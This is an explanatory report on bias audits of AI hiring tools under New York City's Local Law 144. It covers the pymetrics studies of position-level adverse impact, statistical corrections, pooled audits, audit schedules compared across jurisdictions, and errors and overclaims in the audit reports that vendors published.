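The 10.62% is 82 of the 772 positions with enough data to test for Black applicants, not of all 1,746 positions. Those 82 positions received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications because they were unusually large, with about 490 Black applicants each. Their size also made gaps easier to detect. Of all the Black applicants in the study, 30.70% had applied to at least one of them.

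If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions at the same rate as the leading group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the authors' Stanford HAI summary, gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications from Black people.

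Few positions showed adverse impact by sex alone, with 17 against women and one against men. Adverse impact was much more common when sex and race were combined. About 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their group. These comparisons are stricter because each group is compared with the leading group among eight combinations of race and sex.

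Averages for broad occupations didn't reveal most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, yet eight of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with averages below 0.8. They were 0.65 for Black applicants, based on only eight positions, and 0.79 for Asian applicants, based on only ten.

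### Correcting for hundreds of tests

At the usual 5% threshold, 772 tests of perfectly fair models would produce about 39 significant differences by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to limit false alarms to an average of at most 5% of significant results.

The method starts with each test's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Suppose five positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.20. Four of them are below the usual limit of 0.05. The correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives them rising limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its own limit, and counts that result and all those ranked before it as significant. In this example, only the first two results remain significant.

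In the pymetrics data, the correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82, and against Asian applicants from 75 to 47. For Hispanic applicants the number fell from 46 to six, and for white applicants from 17 to four. Most of the evidence of adverse impact therefore remains for Black and Asian applicants, but not for Hispanic and white applicants.

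The uncorrected figures may still matter in law, because an agency investigating one employer over one job makes a single comparison and has no reason to adjust for the hundreds of other jobs in the vendor's records.

### Why the three examinations disagree

The researchers were answering different questions with different evidence:

| | Wilson and colleagues | The company's researchers | Bommasani and colleagues |
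|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the software apply the fairness test correctly? | Do models built to be fair have fair results in use? | Is there adverse impact in individual jobs? |
| Access | Code, manuals and staff | Internal records | Scores, game data and some demographic data |
| Funding and independence | Grant from pymetrics to the university | Current and former staff, no outside funding | Data from pymetrics, which had no veto |
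| Data | Seven finished models, with full data for one | 60 models and about 400,000 applicants | 1,746 positions and about 4.2 million applications |
| Result | Passed | Average ratios of 0.93 to 0.98 | Adverse impact in 10.62% of positions tested for Black applicants |

All three results can be correct, because a model can pass when tested on a balanced set of reference players and fail when tested on the people who apply for a job. For example, the reference set might include Black players from many occupations, while most Black applicants for an engineering job come from two universities and play the games differently. The employer would learn little about those applicants from the test on the reference set.

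Wilson and colleagues had recognised this risk. They couldn't verify that the reference players resembled real applicants, and they regarded the company's checks on live models as a reasonable safeguard. Their audit didn't cover those checks, so its "passed" result didn't apply to the stage at which Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact.

### What the position-level results leave open

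Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, so Bommasani and colleagues couldn't count every affected applicant or test positions where too few people had reported their race. They therefore expect their totals to be too low. They are probably right, but the missing data could make the ratio for any one position too high or too low.

The legal standard also fits some of the data poorly. Only 16% of applicants were recorded as living in the United States, although more than half had no country on record. The most common city was London. A ratio below 0.8 for a job in London may be a sign of unfairness, but US employment law wouldn't normally apply to that job.

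Even for American jobs, adverse impact doesn't prove unlawful conduct. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the scores predicted performance, so they couldn't tell whether an employer could justify a model as related to the job, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employer equally well. Stanford HAI says that the system "discriminated" against applicants' racial groups, but the paper's evidence doesn't support that word in its legal sense.

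The data come from a single vendor that uses games to assess people, and they end in 2022, the year another company acquired pymetrics. They show that pooled results can hide large gaps, but not how common such gaps are in today's résumé-screening software.

### Repeated rejection by one vendor's models

An applicant who fails with one employer may have a lower chance with the next if both use the same vendor. Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer, so an applicant to two of those employers could receive the same score from the same model.

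Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have received none. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, received no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues found more repeated rejection than chance would predict at every number of applications. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and repeated rejection was close to what chance would produce.

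Some of these applicants may have been weak candidates or applied for unsuitable jobs. To examine this, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 people through 495 models. Every person received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But when the researchers simulated applications to a more realistic range of jobs, people needed about 25 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. An impact ratio wouldn't reveal this problem, because the people rejected everywhere could come equally from all groups.

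### Pooling under New York's rules

Under the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's final rule, New York employers that use the same tool may rely on one audit of pooled data if each provides any historical data it has. An employer that has never used the tool may also rely on other employers' data, according to the National Law Review. A hospital about to screen nurses with the tool for the first time could therefore publish ratios based entirely on people who applied for jobs at banks.

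The city's rules, as published by American Legal Publishing, give an example of a pooled audit in which the vendor of a résumé-screening tool gives the auditor selection records from multiple employers, and the auditor calculates one set of ratios. Bommasani and colleagues read this as an instruction to merge jobs as well as employers, and point out that the city's guidance doesn't address the difference between pooled and position-level ratios. Based on their pooled figures, a pymetrics client could have reported ratios of 0.90 for Black applicants and 0.91 for Asian applicants even if its own job was one of the 82 with adverse impact.

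The best argument for pooling is that many jobs attract too few applicants for each job to be tested separately. Suppose five employers use the same model for the same kind of job, and each has 50 white and 50 Black applicants. If the model recommends 50% of the white applicants and 40% of the Black applicants at each employer, z is about 1.0 in each separate audit, which is too low to be statistically significant. Pooling the records gives 250 people in each group and a statistically significant z of about 2.2.

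Requiring separate results for every job would leave many jobs without a useful result. Even with millions of applications, Bommasani and colleagues could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. A small employer would usually have much less data.

Pooling is easiest to defend when the employers use the same model and cut-off for similar jobs, as in the example above. It is much harder to defend when a vendor trains a different model for each client, as pymetrics did, because the pooled ratio then describes a mix of models that was never used to assess any applicant. An auditor with enough records could publish the pooled ratios along with the number of positions tested and the number with adverse impact. This would take little extra work, because the vendor usually already records which job each person applied for.

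## Deciding when to audit again

An audit describes how a tool treated the applicants in the auditor's records. If the tool, the job or the applicants change afterwards, the published ratios may be out of date until someone recalculates them.

### Why audits go out of date

The most obvious cause is retraining, which a vendor may do to make a model more accurate. The new version can score the same résumé differently. Changes can also come from outside the vendor. If a hiring tool sends résumés to another company's language model, that company may replace the model with a newer one. Gao and colleagues found in their name test that older and newer models can differ in which group they favour.

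An employer can also make an audit obsolete without changing the model, for example by raising the cut-off score. Using the tool for a new job has a similar effect, because an audit of cashiers' applications is weak evidence of how the tool will assess analysts.

An audit result can become outdated even if the employer and the vendor leave the tool unchanged, because different people may apply. Suppose a tool advances 50% of men, 50% of women with a relevant degree and 30% of women changing careers without one. In the first year, three-quarters of the women who apply have the degree, so 45% of women advance and their impact ratio is 0.90. The employer then advertises to career changers, and in the second year only a quarter of the women have the degree. Now 35% of women advance and the ratio is 0.70. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the job requires the degree, but the 0.90 figure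 no longer describes applicants' outcomes.

### A model changed two months after its audit

Local Law 144 forbids an employer to use a tool if more than one year has passed since its most recent bias audit. Guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection doesn't mention retraining or new cut-offs, and it doesn't explain when an updated model becomes a different tool.

Suppose an auditor examines a tool on 1 March 2026, using records from the previous 12 months. Each month 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool advances 50% of the men and 45% of the women, a ratio of 0.90. On 1 May the vendor installs a retrained model that still advances 50% of men but only 35% of women, so the ratio falls to 0.70. The employer can still rely on the March audit until 1 March 2027. Between the model change and that date, 2,000 women apply, and the new model advances about 200 fewer of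 them than the old one would have.

The next audit might not reveal the problem either, because the city lets employers limit the period that the records cover. The 2027 result depends heavily on that choice:

| Records used for the 2027 audit | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 to February 2026 (the same as before) | 45.0% | 0.90 |
| March 2025 to February 2027 | 40.8% | 0.82 |
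| March 2026 to February 2027 | 36.7% | 0.73 |
| May 2026 to February 2027 | 35.0% | 0.70 |

The first two choices would keep the ratio above 0.8. Only the last describes the model the employer is using, and the auditor can choose it only if somebody recorded when the model changed.

### Renewals in 2023 and 2024

Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023, 13 of which had 2024 successors they could locate. Almost all the successors had the same auditor and used the same type of data, historical or test, as the year before. The period the data covered varied more. Some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the previous audit, while others used newer data, sometimes combined with older data. An employer might reuse records simply because it has had few new applicants, but a second audit of the same records can't detect changes since the first.

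Also, without a version number, the researchers often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed substantially between the two years, so a different ratio could be due to a new model or to different applicants. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that every audit give the tool's version number and the period its data cover.

The employers behind the 12 reports without a known successor may not all have broken the law. The researchers stopped collecting reports in early November 2024, so an audit from December 2023 would not yet have been due for renewal. Other employers may have stopped using the tool, or decided that the law didn't cover it.

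The researchers may also have missed some successor audits. The city has no public collection of audits, and Gerchick and colleagues think they probably didn't find them all, despite spending hundreds of hours searching employers' and auditors' websites. One report disappeared from its website before they had properly saved it, so they left it out of their data. Employers and auditors also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web addresses, so anyone who hadn't kept a copy lost the earlier results.

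It is safest to assume that at least 13 of the 25 audits were renewed. An audit that nobody can find could still violate the law's publication rule, even if the auditor finished it on time.

### Calendar, trigger or continuous monitoring

A yearly deadline is only one way to schedule audits. An employer could instead order an audit whenever the system changes, or monitor results continuously:

| Schedule | Cost | Data needed | What it can miss |
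|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | A fairly predictable yearly fee | Records of past applicants and outcomes | Changes between audits |
| After a change | Depends on how often the system changes | Sample applications and access to both versions | New kinds of applicants, and changes nobody reports |
| Continuous monitoring | Setting up the system, then regular staff time | A steady supply of outcomes and demographic data | Gaps at employers with few applicants |

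Audits on a fixed schedule are the easiest to enforce, because an official needs only the date of the last one. But they can waste money on a tool that hasn't changed, and a tool that changes every month gets no extra scrutiny.

An audit triggered by a change can find a problem before it affects anyone. In the example, the auditor could have run February's 400 applications through both the old and the new model before 1 May. A fall of ten percentage points in the women's selection rate would have been a good reason to delay the update.

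This method depends on someone deciding which changes matter. The vendor usually knows most about an update but has an incentive to call it minor. Auditing every small repair would be expensive, and no trigger based on the software would catch the change caused by advertising to career changers. A test before release can also miss adverse impact that appears only among real applicants, as the pymetrics studies showed.

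Continuous monitoring would catch both kinds of change if enough people applied. If 200 men and 200 women apply each month, selection rates of 50% and 35% give a z-score of about 3.0 after one month, above the usual threshold of 1.96. An employer with 20 applicants of each sex a month would need more than four months of data to reach it.

Frequent testing also causes false alarms. If an employer tests a perfectly fair tool every month at the usual 5% level, it has about a 46% chance of getting at least one significant result in a year. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real gaps. Monitoring also can't identify the cause of a gap, because the retrained model and the new advertising campaign both produce a ratio of 0.70.

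The company normally does the monitoring itself, so the monitoring isn't independent like an outside audit unless someone else checks it. Outsiders can do repeated checks, as they did under agreements with the lender Upstart and with Meta. For a large employer, the most sensible arrangement is probably to monitor results every month, test each new model or cut-off before using it, and have an outsider examine both the tool and the monitoring once a year. A small employer would have too little data for most of this and would need the vendor to combine results from customers using the same model for similar jobs.

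### Schedules in other laws

Few other rules combine an independent auditor with a fixed deadline. The nearest equivalent to New York City's law is the New York State Legislature's *A. 3779*, a bill that would require yearly assessments across the state. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) relies mainly on notices and records, while the EU's AI Act and California's privacy regulations let companies assess themselves. This was the position in December 2026:

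| Rule | In force? | Must the check be independent? | How often? | Does a change trigger a new check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes | Yes | Every year | No |
| EU AI Act, hiring systems | From 2 December 2027 | No | Before sale, then continuous monitoring | Yes, if the change is substantial |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | From 1 January 2027 | No bias check required | Not applicable | No, but the developer must give notice |
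| California, privacy regulations | Partly, with more from 1 January 2027 | No | At least every three years | Yes, if the change is material |
| New York State, A. 3779 | No, a bill | Yes | Every year | Not expressly |

The AI Act treats software for selecting job applicants as high-risk. Under the text adopted in 2024, the provider, usually the vendor, must itself check that the software meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The provider must repeat the check after a "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the software's purpose. If the software keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count. A vendor could therefore avoid some reassessments by describing expected updates in advance, although it must still monitor the software's performance.

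These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to a delay in writing the technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the postponement mainly gave the EU more time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

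Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies using high-risk systems to assess them at least once a year and within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification, though not through an independent auditor. The act never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed its replacement on 14 May.

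The new Colorado law requires developers to tell employers about "material updates", meaning changes likely to affect a tool's results or performance in a way relevant to its intended use. These can include new model parameters and default settings. The developer does not have to give notice when an employer changes its own cut-off. Developers must keep version numbers and records of changes for at least three years. A rejected applicant can also ask for the tool's version number, if it has one and the developer has supplied it. This would solve part of the problem that Gerchick and colleagues had in New York, but someone would still have to test whether an update changed the gap between groups.

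The start date could still change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), submitted on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the state to give businesses at least 12 months after it publishes the final rules. The October draft kept the January date, and the attorney general's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

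California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, don't require bias testing, but they make the quality and recency of any testing relevant when an applicant alleges discrimination. An employer with a three-year-old audit would have weaker evidence than one that had tested the current version of its system. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers were also considering new testing requirements.

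The state's privacy regulations require covered businesses to assess the risks of using automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring. A business must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. It may conduct the assessment itself and doesn't have to calculate impact ratios. For uses that began before 2026, the first assessment is due by the end of 2027.

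Further privacy rules, including notices to applicants, start on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only when a business uses the technology's output without meaningful human involvement. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer could hardly know whether the tool meets the second condition without testing it.

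New York State's bill A. 3779 would apply to employers with at least 100 employees. An impartial auditor would have to assess each tool no more than a year before its first use and again every year. Each later assessment would have to describe any change in the tool's validity or disparate impact. Employers could not use a tool outside the assessment's scope. An employer whose tool was assessed for hiring cashiers might therefore need a new assessment before using it for analysts, but the bill doesn't expressly require one when the vendor retrains the model.

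New York state lawmakers passed a bill in June that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report yearly on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Employers would write these reports themselves, so they would not be independent bias audits. In late August the bill's sponsors were still asking Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

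## Publishing the results, and what published audits report

New York City leaves publication to employers, so job seekers and researchers have to find the results one company at a time.

### The 2025 audit of Eightfold's matching tool

One of the more detailed summaries is BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), which covers Eightfold's matching model. The model compares a candidate's skills and experience with a job's requirements and produces a score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5. Employers can use the scores to rank outside applicants or staff who want a promotion.

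Eightfold itself tested the model in February 2025, using applications from January 2023 to December 2024. BABL AI then inspected documents and samples of the data, interviewed staff and watched some of the calculations. The summary doesn't name any employers or jobs. Recruiters can adjust the job requirements that the model uses, but Eightfold didn't adjust them for the test, so the results may differ at companies whose recruiters do.

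These are some of the results:

| Group | Applications (millions) | Scoring rate | Impact ratio as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9.54 | 0.624 | 1.000 |
| Men | 11.93 | 0.599 | 0.932 |
| Two or more races | 0.89 | 0.672 | 1.000 |
| White | 5.90 | 0.664 | 0.989 |
| Black | 2.37 | 0.664 | 0.989 |
| Asian | 4.29 | 0.643 | 0.957 |
| Hispanic women | 1.42 | 0.696 | 1.000 |
| Black men | 0.71 | 0.631 | 0.908 |
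| Asian women | 1.45 | 0.631 | 0.907 |

Every ratio is above 0.9. BABL AI also printed ratios for groups that made up less than 2% of the data, although the city would have let it omit them. The figures are based on applications, so someone who applied for 50 jobs is counted 50 times.

The ratio for men should be 0.960 (0.599 divided by 0.624), not 0.932. The mistake makes the gap look slightly larger than it was and doesn't change any conclusion, but BABL AI marked as passed a criterion that requires the ratios to be accurate.

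The scoring rates are also puzzling. BABL AI defines the rate as the share of a group that scored above the median. At most half of all applications can score above the median, yet about 61% of those from people who stated their sex did. Perhaps Eightfold calculated the median from all applications, and those with no demographic information scored lower. Or it may have counted scores equal to the median as above it, which the city's rule doesn't allow. Such scores would be common on a scale with only 11 possible values.

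Most applications aren't in the tables. Sex was unknown for 53.2 million applications (about 71% of the total) and race for 60.3 million (about 79%). BABL AI also reports that 50.9 million were missing "at least" one of the two, but that number can't be smaller than the 60.3 million missing race. It is probably the number missing both.

With so many applications, sampling error is tiny, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from missing demographic information. In the tables, about 66% of the applications that listed both sex and race scored above the median. About 7.9 million others listed sex but aren't in the combined table, presumably because race was unknown, and the share among them works out to about 53%. So the people who left out their race seem to have had noticeably lower scores, and the published ratios may not describe them well.

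### Earlier and later audits of the same tool

BABL AI had audited the same model two years before, and audited it again in 2026. Its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers applications for US jobs in 2021 and 2022. Eightfold describes the latest results in *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026).

| | 2023 audit | 2025 audit | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of the data | 2021–2022 | 2023–2024 | 2024–2025 |
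| Who ran the tests | TruEra | Eightfold | Eightfold |
| Women's ratio | 0.987 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Men's ratio | 1.000 | 0.960 (corrected) | 0.962 |
| Lowest ratio by race | 0.881 (white) | 0.957 (Asian) | 0.938 (Asian) |
| Lowest combined ratio | 0.830 (white women) | 0.907 (Asian women) | 0.880 (Asian women) |
| Applications with race unknown | Not stated | 60.3 million | 85.6 million |

In 2023 Black applicants had the highest scoring rate of any racial group and white applicants the lowest. By 2025 the two groups had the same rate. Eightfold may have changed the model, but the applicants, the testers and the settings had changed too. The 2023 test used whatever settings recruiters at many companies had chosen. The 2025 summary gives no version number for the model, so a reader can't tell which of these changes affected the rates.

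Asian women's ratio fell from 0.932 to 0.907 and then to 0.880. Three audits with different methods are weak evidence of a trend, and the last two both include applications from 2024. Still, a company that wanted to prevent adverse impact would investigate such a fall well before the ratio reached 0.8. Eightfold's page instead describes a "consistent pattern" in which women scored higher than men in every racial group, although its own table shows the opposite for Asian candidates, with 62.1% for women and 64.1% for men.

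The 2023 audit left out applications with no declared sex or race and didn't report how many there were, although the city's rules require that number. Its tables are also hard to reconcile. The scoring rate for all women is 0.508, but the rate for every racial group of women is above 0.60. If all the tables used the same median, applications that gave sex but not race must have scored above it only about 28% of the time. That rate is so low that the tables may have used different medians.

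Reporting of the missing data has improved since then, but more data is now missing. In the 2026 audit, sex was unknown for about 76% of applications and race for about 85%.

### One report on many websites

Many employers simply post the vendor's report. Jump Trading, a trading firm, posted BABL AI's 2025 summary word for word, and NetApp, a data storage company, posted the 2023 one. Okta, a software company, posted BABL AI's *Gem independent bias audit*, which covers another vendor's product. Franklin Templeton, an investment firm, posted Conductor AI's *AEDT Bias Audit* (2024), which uses records from several employers for many kinds of jobs across the United States.

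If the applicant for the data analyst's job looked up such a report after her rejection, she would learn how the tool had scored millions of applications to unnamed companies, but not how many women the company she applied to had rejected or what cut-off it used.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) argues that each employer should have to publish its own report. The city's rule on pooled data seems to allow sharing, but a reader usually can't check whether a particular employer contributed any records.

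Some employers do publish their own audits. Morgan Stanley posted audits by a different auditor, BLDS, of its use of Eightfold's model. The accounting firm PwC based *Independent bias audit* (2026) on its own past records because it hadn't yet started using the tool. It finished the audit on 21 May 2026 and said it would start using the tool no earlier than 17 June. PwC doesn't concede that the law covers the tool. BABL AI and Conductor AI also take no position on that question in their reports.

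### How often ratios fall below 0.8

Two groups of researchers have collected published audits and counted the low impact ratios, and their results seem to conflict. Wright and colleagues worked with 155 students, who searched employers' websites in October and November 2023. After removing duplicates, they had 13 reports with 386 impact ratios. They report that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, but also that nine were below it, which would be 2.3%, so the true share above 0.8 may be nearer 98%. Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. These contained 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job as a separate audit, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

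The two findings are compatible because they count different things:

| What the researchers counted | Share with a ratio below 0.8 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Single ratios | 2–4% | Wright and colleagues |
| Sets of ratios (by sex, by race or by both combined) | 23% | Gerchick and colleagues |
| Whole audits | 53% | Gerchick and colleagues |

A full audit under New York's rules has 23 ratios: two by sex, seven by race and 14 for the combinations. If 116 audits each had all 23, there would be 2,668 ratios. If 61 of those audits (53%) each had just one ratio below 0.8, only 61 of the ratios (about 2.3%) would be low. Real audits often leave out some ratios and may have more than one low ratio, but the example shows how both percentages can be right.

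The difference is easy to miss when restating the result. Even Wright and colleagues write at one point that 96% of the *reports* had ratios above 0.8, and Galdón-Clavell repeats this.

All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from results by race or by race and sex combined, and none came from comparing men with women. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The other 59% had no clear pattern, as one would expect if some of the low ratios came from chance in small groups.

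Counting whole audits is more useful for checking whether a tool has any warning signs, but it makes the problem look more widespread than counting ratios does, because one small group is enough to put an audit in the 53%. It also counts the same results more than once when several employers publish them.

Neither count describes hiring software in general, because companies with bad results may not publish them. Before Wright and colleagues began their study, one employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer didn't reply when they asked about it, and may have just stopped using the tool. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Interviewees also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. This evidence is second-hand,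 and Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't prove that employers withhold bad results. But publishing a low ratio can help someone who sues the employer, and the employer's lawyers may consider a city fine the smaller risk.

### Repeated results and missing details

Gerchick and colleagues use the term "silent duplicates" for identical results that appear more than once without explanation. They think reports posted by Citizens, the airline JetBlue, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington probably included results from the same analyses of HireVue tools. For example, a table of results by sex in Pfizer's 2023 report matched one in Burlington's report on jobs for interns and new graduates. All the duplicates were in audits by DCI Consulting Group, and all but one of the cases involved HireVue tools.

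Sharing results this way may be legal, since the city allows pooled data. But someone who read all four reports could easily mistake them for four separate pieces of evidence that a tool was fair or unfair.

Ratios above 1, which appeared in 54% of the audits, can also mislead. If an auditor compares every group with one that has a selection rate of 50%, although another group has a rate of 60%, a third group with a rate of 42% will have a ratio of 0.84. The city's formula would give 0.70, so a reader who checks only for ratios below 0.8 would miss the gap.

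Many reports lack basic facts. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires this information. In 62% they couldn't tell which job the audit covered, although the law doesn't require this information. In 3.4% they couldn't identify the auditor. Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted 20% of impact ratios because the groups were too small, and that most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups. One report, on the property company Lendlease, contained no ratios by race.

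Even complete reports can be hard to find. Wright and colleagues gave each student up to 30 minutes per employer to look for an audit report. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages and often found none. Some employers had put theirs in a website's footer, a list of frequently asked questions or a drop-down menu. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be audit reports actually were. The rest included privacy notices, diversity statements and financial audits. Wright and colleagues concluded that none of the 13 reports explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

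Some new reports replace old ones at the same web address, so Gerchick and colleagues made permanent copies of those they found and kept a public list of them. Without such copies, an employer could replace a bad result with a better one and leave no trace of the change.

### Claims that go further than the audit

The bank Standard Chartered has posted *Understanding Your Assessment*, an applicants' guide to the game-based tests that pymetrics developed. The guide presents a 2025 audit by BABL AI as confirmation that the tools are "fair and unbiased". BABL AI's report, attached to the guide, states that the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free".

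The guide also colours ratios from 0.9 to 1.0 green and labels them "No Evidence of Bias". The lowest ratio in the audit, 0.914 for Asian applicants, is in that range. But the label is unreliable because this ratio is pooled, which can hide adverse impact in individual positions. In Bommasani and colleagues' study of the company's earlier models, the pooled ratio for Asian applicants was also 0.91, despite adverse impact in 47 positions.

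Gerchick and colleagues found other examples. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group. An online dashboard by the auditing firm Warden AI, for the vendor Beamery, marked every result green, although the audit had used only test data.

Gerchick and colleagues also criticise an auditor that gave a tool a "pass" when most applicants' demographic information was missing, and cite the Eightfold audits as examples. They found no published audit by that auditor with a failing result. The method BABL AI describes may explain this. In the last stage, the auditor drafts a report and certifies the system if the company has met the criteria, so a company that fell short might never receive a report it could publish.

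Eightfold's page on its 2026 audit opens by promising "no summaries, no spin" and marks each ratio with a tick, but it also reports the missing data and states that no audit can certify a model as free of bias. Eightfold's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026) acknowledges that some of the data for that product's audit were synthetic. That audit also covered age, which the law doesn't require.

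### What auditing firms report about their clients

Gerchick and colleagues' collection ends in November 2024, but they released their data and code so that others could extend it. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies' posted audits for an audit published in December 2025, but they were assessing how well the city enforced the law.

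The auditing firm Warden AI has published a broader summary, *The State of AI Bias in Talent Acquisition 2025*, which draws on more than 150 audits and over a million test samples. eCommerceNews Australia reports that the audits involved more than 100 vendors and that 85% of the models met industry fairness thresholds. Warden AI found differences of up to 40% between vendors. It also concluded that AI is typically fairer than people, and in some cases up to 45% fairer for women and racial minorities.

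Warden AI has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells continuous bias audits to software vendors and employers, according to its entry in the OECD's catalogue. Those customers benefit from evidence that audited AI is fair. Beamery, whose all-green dashboard Gerchick and colleagues had questioned, describes itself as a "proud" contributor to the report. Vendors that pay for continuous audits may also be more careful than those that don't.

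Still, Warden AI reported the 15% of models that failed, which a firm that wanted only to flatter its customers could have left out. That figure isn't comparable with the 53% from New York. Warden AI counted models that failed its thresholds on test samples, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with any ratio below 0.8, mostly based on data from real applicants. The comparison with people is harder to assess. A fair test would give the same applications to recruiters and to the software, and "up to 45%" describes only the most favourable case.

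### A register, a fixed format and permanent copies

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send their audits to a central public collection, as do Wright and colleagues. Gerchick and colleagues propose that the enforcement agency run the collection and that employers be required to register an audit before they start using a tool. They cite the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, where the US government already collects financial audits, as a precedent. Employers would also post each audit on their own websites, at a standard address that includes the law's name and the year, and keep old audits available.

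A register would make it harder to replace a report quietly, and researchers could detect duplicates by comparing files. It would be less useful to a job seeker who doesn't know what an impact ratio is. Wright and colleagues say that even a well-informed applicant can't do much with a ratio without knowing how the employer's human reviewers compare, so they want employers to also report on the alternative to the software.

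The reports also need a common format. They now come as documents, slide presentations and web pages, and some of the tables had to be copied by hand for Gerchick and colleagues' study. Gerchick and colleagues recommend machine-readable files that work with assistive software and have separate fields for the tool's version, the date of first use and the period of the data. They also want auditors to explain how records from different employers were combined. A form that automatically calculated ratios from the rates would have prevented the error in the 2025 Eightfold audit.

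Auditors could also report how much their results vary for reasons unrelated to the tool. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* proposes a standard with nine fields, each meant to prevent a particular misreading. It tested audits that compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. Hiding some or all of the demographic labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but repeating the audit with complete labels and a different random starting point changed it in 53.8%. The repeat also drew a somewhat different sample of people, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The experiment used census data, not job applications, but hiring audits also need a baseline for this kind of variation.

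Gerchick and colleagues would let auditors state an overall conclusion only under published guidelines, so that "pass" means the same thing in every report. They would also require employers to name the people who reviewed the results and explain how they decide what to change.

A reporting format cannot ensure that the data a company submits are true. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino therefore suggest that regulators choose a small share of audited systems at random, run them with the developers and auditors, and check that the results match the submitted data. Their firm sells auditing software, but this proposal would expose its customers to more scrutiny.

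### Privacy and trade secrets

Pooled figures can hide disparities in particular jobs or stages of hiring. In Barcelona, women made up 51.5% of those registered with the employment agency and 49.8% of those hired, so the overall result looked fair. But Galdón-Clavell found that women's impact ratio for shortlisting in full-time jobs was 0.758. Publishing results for each employer and job could help, but there are two good reasons for caution.

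One is applicants' privacy. Suppose a company publishes separate results for its data analyst job, and only one Native Hawaiian woman applied. If her group's selection rate is 0%, anyone who knows she applied can tell the software rejected her. New York's 2% exception wouldn't protect her, because it lets the auditor omit the impact ratio but not the number of applicants or the selection rate. Pooling a million applications removes almost all of this risk. A rule against publishing rates for groups of fewer than, say, ten people would do the same, and would leave the results for larger groups intact.

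The other reason is commercial. Results for each customer could reveal who uses a vendor's product, how many people apply to each company and how selective it is. An employer might reasonably object to its competitors learning this. A vendor could largely address this objection by labelling its customers A, B and C, though a very large employer might still be recognisable from its number of applicants.

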